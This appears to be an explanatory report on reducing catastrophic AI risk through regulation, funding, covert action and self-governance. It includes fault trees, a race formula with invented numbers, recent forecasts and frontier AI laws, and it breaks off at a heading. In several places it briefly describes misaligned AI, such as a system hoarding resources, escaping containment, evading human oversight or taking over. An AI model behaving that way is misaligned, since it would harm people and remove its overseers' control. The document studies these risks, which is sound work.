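# Managing the human research and development process behind advanced AI to reduce catastrophic risk

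## The people, money and practices that produce advanced AI

There are two broad approaches to preventing a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. One is to manage the human research and development process, through the laws, funders and working practices that affect the people who build the technology. The other is to design AI systems that stay safe however capable they become. Barrett and Baum (2017) drew this distinction in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development*, when the AI they had in mind seemed far off. Both were risk analysts at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, and had studied nuclear war and synthetic biology before AI.

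### Superintelligence, catastrophe and misalignment

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across almost all kinds of thinking. It is still hypothetical, and definitions of it vary. Barrett and Baum's chapter defines it as intelligence vastly beyond humanity's across a broad range of domains, whereas their earlier paper, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), required superiority "in all respects". The looser definition is more useful for thinking about danger, because a system that could outwit all humans in science, military strategy and finance could be dangerous even if it were bad at something else.

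US government usage has made the word "superintelligence" less clear. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). As Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order keeps the old statutory definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans set. That definition includes spam filters, so federal documents written since the order may use "Super Intelligence", as two capitalised words, for ordinary software.

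The strongest models of December 2026 work for long stretches on hard, open-ended problems without supervision, though they fall short of superintelligence in the usual sense. In September, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, concluded that its model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

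Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a global disaster, up to human extinction. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) sets the minimum at serious damage to human well-being worldwide and at least ten million deaths. Companies and legislators do not all use that threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to fit Californian and European law, acknowledges that the company's older in-house framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Two assurances that a model's catastrophic risk is low may therefore rely on different definitions.

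Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It requires no malice from the developers or the system. The standard illustration comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal was to win at chess. More resources would help it win, so it would keep acquiring them, even if this harmed the people who were using them. Sotala and Yampolskiy point to a milder case from 2010, when rapid automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of the American stock market. Even when its owners mean well, software can do damage before a human supervisor has time to react.

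### From funding to release

A frontier developer (a company or state project that trains the most capable models) takes each model through roughly six stages, and different people can change the outcome at each stage.

Big technology firms are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and equipment, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Investors can attach conditions to that money or withhold it, but a company's board of directors decides how much weight to give their wishes. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when they make safety decisions, not stockholders' financial interests. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well such a rule withstands commercial pressure. In August 2026, TNW's *OpenAI split up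 the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) described a reorganisation ahead of a planned share offering. OpenAI replied that it had not disbanded the team and that its research leaders in the area all reported to its head of safety.

Governments also have financial leverage as customers, and they do not always use it to encourage caution. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the Pentagon declared the developer Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the decision "Orwellian".

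The money buys compute, the chips and data centres on which AI models train and run. Few people have much influence over its supply. Sotala and Yampolskiy report an argument by the essayist Gwern Branwen that progress in chips depends on a few expensive, centralised factories, which governments could easily regulate and nobody could build in secret. Chip designers such as Nvidia choose their customers within the limits of export law, and cloud companies, which rent out computing power, can refuse a job. Local residents also have a say, because a data centre needs a site and a great deal of electricity, and opposition to new ones has spread across both American parties. Anthony Berglas, who once proposed outlawing more powerful processors, later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer thought effective restriction possible.

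Researchers use compute to train a model, first on enormous quantities of data and then through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward signal when it succeeds. Because they choose the tasks and rewards, researchers are the people closest to the source of any misalignment. Executives decide whether a training run starts and whether it continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its ideal is the safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though it concedes that equal rigour is difficult for AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC the next day that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training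 a model".

Testing involves more outsiders than any earlier stage. A developer's own staff test a model against its safety framework, the published statement of which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra was the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, which required it to add stronger safeguards. Independent organisations, called external evaluators, may also check the developer's work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

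The American government also tests models, with developers' consent. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) reported agreements in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The government's testing centre, CAISI, had no permanent legal standing when the companies signed. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that the White House met the main developers in August to discuss a further voluntary framework. Officials had no plans to publish it, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). If a developer fails a test under private rules, customers and voters will probably never hear of it, so the developer faces little pressure from them.

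Next, often well before public release, the developer's own staff start using the model. Internal use carries its own risks, particularly once staff hand AI research over to the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks and given to a limited number of employees, who ran into new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. The people with power at this stage are engineers who notice something odd and managers willing to act on it. Formal rules cover internal use only partly. OpenAI's governance framework applies to models in external use, and to internal ones in some cases where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight.

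Release is the decision that outsiders see. Executives normally make it, and a board may be able to overrule them. *Not For Private Gain* describes OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee as "supposedly" able to halt a release. Rugaber and colleagues report that on 28 September 2026 the company halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can still restrict or withdraw it after release, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats protection against misuse after release as a separate task from containing models during research. Release is nearly irrevocable for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

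### Why the human process might be manageable

Barrett and Baum argue for intervening among all these people because researchers and developers typically do not intend to cause harm, so any harm would come through accidents and unintended consequences. Unlike a terrorist, who wants the disaster and has to be defeated, a developer who would be horrified by it has reasons of their own to accept a warning, pay for a precaution or report a fault. Process management can therefore work partly by giving people information and procedures that they would welcome. Barrett and Baum also argue that the development of superintelligence resembles that of other emerging technologies, so analysts can borrow established methods such as fault trees, which map the combinations of events that lead to an accident, and cost-effectiveness analysis.

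However, well-meaning people can misjudge danger. Barrett and Baum cite research on near misses, which are disasters that people narrowly avoided by luck. People who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur tend to lower their estimate of the future risk, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened tend to raise it. A well-meaning laboratory could therefore raise or lower its estimate after the same incident.

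Competition weakens the argument more. Sotala and Yampolskiy relay the economist James Miller's point that as the number of developers grows, each becomes more likely to take a risk, reasoning that someone else will take it first. This can happen even if all of them sincerely want a safe outcome. The motive argument gives grounds to expect developers to cooperate with measures that require little of them or that bind all competitors at once, but much weaker grounds when a developer that takes precautions would fall behind its competitors.

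Technical safety and process management also overlap. Someone has to pay for technical safety research, and someone has to insist that a developer use the results, and both of these are matters of process.

### The levers and their expected drawbacks

A lever is a way for someone inside or outside an AI developer to change how AI is developed. Barrett and Baum named three levers and predicted a benefit and some drawbacks for each. They based these predictions on general considerations and a few precedents, without taking any measurements.

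Regulation can restrict risky research directly, within one jurisdiction or across several through treaties and trade agreements. Barrett and Baum expected regulation to be costly and to hinder harmless work. They also thought universal agreement and enforcement unlikely, so risky research could continue in unregulated countries or institutions. This is displacement, the movement of restricted work to places, firms or models that the restriction does not cover. In their 2016 model, review boards would assess research projects and could forbid dangerous ones, but a board might misjudge which projects are dangerous or never learn of secret ones.

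In covert action, security agencies secretly target a dangerous project. The chapter's precedent is Stuxnet, a computer virus reportedly used against Iran's nuclear programme. Such an operation can slow a project, "at least for a while", but it may also provoke a popular backlash, harden the resolve of the project's leaders and give them a reason to hide it. Concealment would also make the other levers less effective, because inspectors and safety researchers can do little about a project they cannot find.

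Fewer people oppose funding for safety research. Governments, companies and foundations can all provide it, and it raises the chance that safety measures exist before superintelligence does. Barrett and Baum described the risk as a race in which safety measures come too late if they come after superintelligence. They warned that some measures might take longer to develop than superintelligence itself, and that specialists did not agree on which approaches were best. A funder could therefore spend heavily on the wrong ones. Delay and funding are both needed, because time gained through regulation or sabotage reduces the risk only if somebody uses it to make safety measures ready.

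The chapter drew on Sotala and Yampolskiy's wider survey of the previous decades' proposals for responding to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of fields. They sorted the proposals into three groups: societal action; external constraints on an AI's behaviour, such as confining it to an isolated computer; and internal constraints, which shape its goals or design. The societal proposals ranged from doing nothing to giving up the technology, and included integrating AGI into society, regulating research and enhancing human abilities. Barrett and Baum's process management corresponds to this group, while the two kinds of constraint are technical measures.

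Sotala and Yampolskiy favoured regulation despite its difficulties, mainly because they thought an arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes. They dismissed complete relinquishment as unviable because they had found no precedent for permanently abandoning a technology with so many uses. In 2015 they also thought AGI regulation was unlikely in the near future, a forecast that fits less well now that California and the European Union both have laws on frontier models.

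Barrett and Baum's list includes little on self-governance, the approach that has grown most since then. They mention corporations only among the bodies that could impose rules within their own domains. By 2026 self-governance had become the main American policy. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, signed an accord with President Trump. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, by Duball, gives its formal title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review internal and external auditors' reports. Trump called these steps "morally binding", and the text leaves open the possibility of making them legally binding later.

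Self-governance has an advantage over the other levers because a developer sees its own training runs and internal incidents as they happen, and can stop a run the same day. The drawback is that the developer also bears the burden of any restraint it applies. Rugaber and colleagues quote Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, who sees no substitute for legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, because the public suffers the consequences of their unsafe decisions. They also note that the companies had already adopted some of the promised measures in some form, or committed to them before.

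## How to estimate what a lever does to the risk

Barrett and Baum predicted a benefit and some drawbacks for each lever, but choosing between levers also requires knowing how large the effects are. To estimate this, risk analysts first list the events that would have to happen for the catastrophe to occur. They then ask which of those events a lever makes less likely, and by how much.

### Fault trees

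A fault tree is a diagram with a disaster at the top and, beneath it, the events and conditions that could combine to cause it. Logic gates join the layers. The event above an AND gate happens only if everything directly below the gate happens, while the event above an OR gate needs only one of them. Engineers use fault trees to study nuclear power plants, and Barrett and Baum drew a simple one for superintelligence.

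The tree has four conditions under an AND gate. Superintelligence must be physically possible, somebody must build it, it must gain a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough superiority to dominate the world), and it must act unsafely. People could meet the second condition either by building a superintelligence directly or by building a "seed" AI that designs better and better successors. The fourth condition requires both that pursuing the system's goals would cause a catastrophe and that nothing deters the system.

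Because the four conditions are joined by an AND gate, preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is the product of their four probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold, so halving any one of them halves the total. With an OR gate, blocking one route still leaves another open. For example, a rule that stopped people from building superintelligence directly would leave the seed route open, so its effect would depend on how many developers switched to that route.

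Regulation and covert action mainly affect whether somebody builds the system. Safety research affects whether the system acts unsafely and, if the research produces better containment methods, whether the system gains a decisive advantage. Self-governance can affect all three, since a company can stop a training run, test a model's goals or restrict what the model can access. No lever changes whether superintelligence is physically possible.

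Barrett and Baum's 2016 model expands the tree to six main conditions and maps five interventions onto it. "Takeoff" here means the rise from seed AI to superintelligence.

| Intervention | How it would work | What it makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Review boards | Assess research projects and stop or redirect dangerous ones | Somebody builds a seed AI, or builds a superintelligence with no containment |
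| Encouraging safety research | Provide funding, open platforms for safe development and norms of responsibility | Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail |
| Enhancing human abilities | Help people keep up with AI, for example through brain-computer interfaces | A slow takeoff outruns human control |
| Confinement | Build restrictions into the AI, such as allowing it only to answer questions | A superintelligence escapes containment |
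| AI enforcement | Use other AIs to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage | A superintelligence escapes containment |

An intervention may work better at one point in the tree than at another. Barrett and Baum suggest that review boards might work well for AI modelled partly on the brain, which could need large dedicated projects, and less well for AI that emerges from existing networks such as the internet.

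Developers might build several kinds of safety measure into a seed AI, such as safe goals, goals that stay stable as the system improves itself, and openness to correction. Barrett and Baum were also unsure whether one of these would be enough or whether a safe system needed all of them, so they labelled the gate connecting them in the tree "AND/OR?". If one is enough, it makes sense for a funder to back the most promising, but if all are needed, completing all but one achieves nothing.

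### The race as a formula

A tree like this leaves out the timing of the race between safety measures and superintelligence. Barrett and Baum gave no formula for it, but one follows from a standard result about random arrivals.

Suppose that dangerous AI arrives at a constant rate a and adequate safety at a constant rate s. A rate of 0.2 a year means an average wait of five years and about an 18% chance of arrival within the first year. For danger to come first at time t, dangerous AI must arrive then and safety must not have arrived already. The probability density for this is a·e^(−at) × e^(−st). Adding it up over all future times gives the probability that danger comes first:

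P = a/(a + s)

Now suppose that a lever stops all dangerous work for d years while safety work carries on. The chance that safety has still not arrived when the stop ends is e^(−sd). The race then starts again from the same position, so:

P = e^(−sd) × a/(a + s)

These formulas rest on strong assumptions. They assume that the two rates stay constant and that neither arrival affects the other. They also assume that every developer adopts adequate safety once it exists, that it never fails, and that dangerous AI always causes a catastrophe if it arrives first. An analyst who thinks it would cause one only half the time can halve the results, and the ranking of the levers stays the same.

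The delay formula also assumes that waiting does no harm in itself. Barrett and Baum (2016) give a reason to doubt this. A seed AI built earlier would have slower hardware and less advanced software to work with, so its takeoff might be slower and easier to contain. A long delay could therefore leave less time to respond during the takeoff, even though it gives safety researchers more time to prepare.

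### A worked example with invented numbers

The rates in this table are invented, to show how the calculation works. They are not estimates of the real risk.

| Case | a (per year) | s (per year) | Delay | Chance that danger comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lever | 0.2 | 0.1 | None | 67% |
| A rule that halves dangerous work | 0.1 | 0.1 | None | 50% |
| The same rule, with half the restricted work moving elsewhere | 0.15 | 0.1 | None | 60% |
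| More safety research | 0.2 | 0.15 | None | 57% |
| Sabotage that delays all dangerous work | 0.2 | 0.1 | Two years | 55% |

With these numbers, the rule is the best lever if it covers everyone and the worst if it does not. The rule loses 60% of its benefit when half the restricted work moves elsewhere.

The levers also interact. Raising s to 0.15 and imposing a two-year delay together lower the risk by 24 percentage points, to 42%. This is slightly more than the sum of their separate effects, because faster safety work gets more done during the delay.

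Each lever has a break-even point, at which its side effects cancel its benefit. The two-year delay achieves nothing if it provokes the target into working permanently at a rate of about 0.44 afterwards, a little more than double the original rate. A longer delay can withstand more acceleration. If the delay lasts just over four years, there is a one-in-three chance that safety arrives during it, which equals the chance of safety winning with no lever. No later acceleration can then make the sabotage counterproductive.

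For safety research the break-even point is simpler, because the result depends only on the ratio of a to s. Raising s by half, from 0.1 to 0.15, achieves nothing if the same work also raises a by half, from 0.2 to 0.3. This could happen if a method for controlling AI also made AI more capable. Barrett and Baum wrote that anyone encouraging research has to know whether a particular activity would raise or lower the risk.

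Break-even points are often more useful than the percentages. A security official may have no idea of the value of *a* but still have a view on whether an attacked project would double its pace.

### Cost-effectiveness and the value of information

A full comparison would also include what each lever costs. Cost-benefit analysis, the usual method, requires a price for the catastrophe, and Barrett and Baum found published values for preventing human extinction that ranged from $600 trillion to infinity. With an infinite value, any reduction in risk would justify any expense.

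Cost-effectiveness analysis avoids this by looking for the cheapest way to reach a fixed goal. In the worked example, halving a, doubling s or a delay of about 2.9 years would each lower the risk from 67% to 50%. If that is the goal, the analyst compares the costs of the three options, including the benefits that people forgo if useful AI arrives later. Barrett and Baum thought that complete relinquishment might greatly reduce the risk, but could be expensive to enforce and would sacrifice the benefits of superintelligence and related technology. Safety research might therefore reduce the risk more cheaply, "depending on the details".

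Analysts can also estimate the value of learning more before acting. The expected value of perfect information is how much better the result would be, on average, if they knew some uncertain fact for sure before deciding than if they decided with what they know now.

Suppose that sabotage would delay dangerous work by two years, as before, but has even odds of provoking the target into a rate of 0.6. The risk rises to 70% if the target is provoked and falls to 55% otherwise. The average is 62.4%, compared with 67% for doing nothing, so an official who cannot find out more and cares only about this risk should go ahead. An official who knew how the target would react would go ahead only in the harmless case, which would lower the average risk by about 1.8 points, to 60.6%.

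That figure is an upper limit on the value of intelligence about the target's reaction, because real intelligence is imperfect. The limit is zero if nothing the official could learn would change the decision. For example, if the provoked rate were 0.4 instead of 0.6, sabotage would reduce the risk whether or not the target reacted, so the official would have no reason to gather that intelligence.

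### What expert estimates can support

Nobody can observe how often superintelligence arrives, so a and s have to come largely from expert judgment. Barrett and Baum thought the people who understand AI best might not be the best at forecasting technology. So they proposed that AI experts identify which steps lead to superintelligence, and that forecasting specialists estimate how long such steps usually take. They also wanted models to include intermediate predictions that people could check.

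Recent predictions of this kind have been poor. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. AI researchers expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, expected even less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but by September 2026 AI had almost reached the score he expected on a hard mathematics test in 2030. Leaders of AI companies expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

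Some independent forecasters also predicted faster progress than occurred. The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario against events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

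All these forecasts concern a or something close to it. Estimates of s are scarcer, and Barrett and Baum noted that models of when safety measures would arrive were less developed than models of when superintelligence would. This gap is serious because the formula needs both. With a at 0.2, an expert who expects adequate safety to take 50 years on average would put the risk at 91%, while one who expects it to take two years would put it at 29%. The value of s can also change which lever reduces the risk more. In the worked example, halving a reduces it more than a two-year delay does, but once s passes about 0.2, the delay reduces it more.

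Estimating a lever's effect also requires a conditional forecast, such as how the risk would change if governments halted the largest training runs. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. Good forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive would therefore give a baseline for a, but would not show how far a law or an act of sabotage would change it.

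### Shorter forecasts and changing rates

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its AI timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They reach this milestone roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such an AI would be close to superintelligence, though it might not be far more capable than the experts.

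A constant rate matching the 35–65% forecast would be about 0.4 to 0.9 a year. If s stayed at the invented value of 0.1, danger would have roughly an 80–90% chance of coming first.

Short timelines also change which lever works best. With the rate a at 0.9, a two-year delay lowers the risk by 16 points, halving a lowers it by eight, and raising s by half lowers it by four. The delay does more than halving a because the average wait is only about a year, so halving a adds one year while the delay adds two. Slow levers also lose value. A research programme that needs three years to produce results, or a treaty that takes three years to negotiate, has no effect on a race that ends in two.

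The same forecast shows why the rates are unlikely to be constant. Lifland and colleagues relied most on an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up is due to AI itself. If better AI speeds up AI research, a rises over time. Suppose a is 0.2 for one year and 0.9 after that, while s stays at 0.1. The risk is then 84%, compared with 67% if a had stayed at 0.2.

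When a is rising, the effect of a delay depends on what it stops. If all progress towards dangerous AI stops for two years, the risk in this example falls by 15 points. If sabotage holds up the leading projects while the underlying techniques keep improving, those projects resume at the faster rate and the risk falls by only 10 points. An acceleration would do no harm if it raised s as much as a, and AI that can do research might speed up safety work too. Lifland and colleagues do not rely on this, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher.

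These forecasts have changed a lot within a year. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported little further change in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in an earlier method that relied on the length of coding tasks AI can complete. Less than three months later, they saw a speed-up that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance. Their methods now give median dates for a superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028.

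Other forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's estimate. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a prediction by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article in the defence press, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the best case for slower progress toward superintelligence. METR measured how far AI is speeding up AI research, but not whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. That might depend on data from other fields that is slow to collect. METR's results therefore give no reason to change the view of anyone who already expected progress to stall at that step. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not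 settled on a view. The objection seems right about what the evidence covers, and it leaves the date of superintelligence much less certain than the date of automated AI research.

Averaging Tadepalli's view with that of Lifland and colleagues would produce a date between theirs and hide why they disagree. Barrett and Baum warned against this use of averages. It would be better to run the calculation with and without the bottleneck and see whether the choice of lever changes.

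### Risks outside the race

The race formula covers one kind of catastrophe, in which a single powerful system is built before anyone can make it safe. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They thought fault trees alone "may be too simplistic" for catastrophic risks from AI, because the diagrams reduce causes to events that either happen or do not, linked in straight chains. Competition between developers fits such chains poorly, because each company's haste gives the others a reason to hurry.

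Koessler and Schuett recommend bow tie analysis, among other techniques. It places the feared event between its causes and its consequences, and adds the controls that might prevent the event or limit its consequences. They also recommend the Delphi technique, in which experts make forecasts that an organiser then collates. In a third technique, system-theoretic process analysis, analysts work backwards from an undesired event and ask how each control might fail to have its intended effect. For a licensing law, for example, an analyst would ask what happens if the inspector lacks access or the developer moves the work abroad. Koessler and Schuett accept that putting numbers on catastrophic AI risk is especially hard, but think analysts should at least try, because numbers make concerns concrete and easier to compare.

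More recent work covers a wider range of disasters. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six kinds of catastrophe step by step from hazard to harm: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. For each, Chin considers whether to intervene closer to the technology's development or closer to the harm.

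Sudden loss of control is closest to Barrett and Baum's scenario, and Chin's remedies for it are mainly upstream, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. Gradual loss of control needs different remedies. In Chin's example, capable AI spreads through the economy and displaces workers until people can no longer support themselves and lose control over their lives. No single system has to gain a decisive advantage. Upstream restrictions are hard to apply because most people want the capabilities that cause the problem, so most of the responsibility falls to those who manage AI's place in the economy and make sure that people's needs are met. A lever that did well in the race calculation might do little to prevent gradual loss of control.

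A lever can also lower one risk and raise another. In Chin's geopolitical pathway, competition over AI raises tension between states until some minor trigger starts a war. Sabotaging a rival's project could improve a state's odds in the race but make that war more likely. An official would need a probability for each outcome to judge whether the sabotage was worthwhile, and Chin's pathways do not include any.

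## The view that law should limit or halt dangerous development

Supporters of binding law argue that good intentions are not enough, because a developer bears only part of the harm it risks and can lose business if it pays for precautions that a competitor skips. They conclude that only a rule binding every competitor will help, but they disagree about how strict it should be. Their proposals range from requiring published safety reports to banning superintelligence worldwide.

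### Why caution needs to bind rivals too

Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. On average it prevents $10 billion of damage, so society gains from it. But a company worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, so the precaution saves its shareholders only $0.5 billion on average, half of what it costs them.

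Competition can defeat a precaution even when it would be worth the shareholders' money. Suppose that two companies each expect a profit of $10 billion. Safety testing costs $1 billion, and a company that tests while its rival does not will release later and lose $3 billion of profit to the rival. Each company that skips testing adds $2 billion to the accident losses that both companies can expect. A company with no rival would test, because it would pay $1 billion to avoid losing $2 billion. With a rival, the profits look like this:

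| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A: $9bn, B: $9bn | A: $4bn, B: $11bn |
| **A skips testing** | A: $11bn, B: $4bn | A: $6bn, B: $6bn |

Company A earns $2 billion more by skipping testing, whatever company B does. The same is true for B, so both skip it and each earns $6 billion. A law requiring both to test would raise each company's profit to $9 billion, before counting any benefit to the public. If testing brought each company more than $2 billion in extra profit from customers, both would test without a law.

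The example helps explain why people in the industry ask for rules. According to the Office of Congressman Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) made an early and influential case for such rules. Its 25 authors, who included some of the founders of modern AI, warned in *Science* that companies might cut corners on safety to gain a competitive edge, "leaving society to deal with the consequences". They thought militaries and governments faced the same pressure, since a state that insists on human checks may fall behind one that lets AI decide. They wanted governments to be ready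 to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying capabilities appeared.

Some of them have since gone further. In October 2025 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The 2024 paper, by contrast, would have let development continue until something alarming appeared.

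### Disclosure and incident reports

The weakest legal instrument requires developers to disclose what they know without restricting what they release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly works this way. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The larger companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. The law protects whistleblowers. The state's attorney general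 enforces the law and can seek up to $1 million per violation from the larger companies. A penalty of that size would not change either company's choice in the example above.

California had considered a stronger law. According to *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), prepared for state legislators, the earlier SB 1047 would have prohibited the release or use of models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would also have required safeguards and outside audits, and created a state board to oversee frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, although he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". New York and Illinois have since passed frontier AI laws, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

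The European Union's AI Act asks for more. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. Developers of these models must:

- notify the European Commission that a model has reached the threshold;
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
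- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware against attack.

These duties began in August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission enforces them through its AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

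Neither law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. The European duties also apply only once a model reaches the European market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research can fall outside them.

Many supporters of regulation think disclosure is too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups argued in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026) that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards, because voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, draws the same lesson from social media, where Congress left companies to regulate themselves. He likes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wants a law that makes every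 company accept them.

### Three American bills

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Three now stand out. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. Maloy is a Republican, so the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties.

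*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three bills. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
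| Main control | Outside checks, with no binding federal safety standards | A licence before release | Government safety standards and tests before use |
| Internal use | Emergency orders could reach it in the July version | The licence applies to release | Tests come before internal deployment too |
| Who can block a model | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, by refusing a licence | Commerce Secretary |
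| Limits on pace | None | None | Limits on growth in capabilities or inputs, and minimum human oversight |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, which is a change from the summer. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that the July version of the act would have stopped states from passing new laws on frontier developers' transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws, in exchange for a federal duty of care and a federal power to block unsafe models.

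A federal law can leave the public with less protection than before. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft Anthropic circulated to lawmakers might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. The July FRONTIER Act carried a similar risk. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the act's emergency orders would have been the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

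#### Who should do the testing

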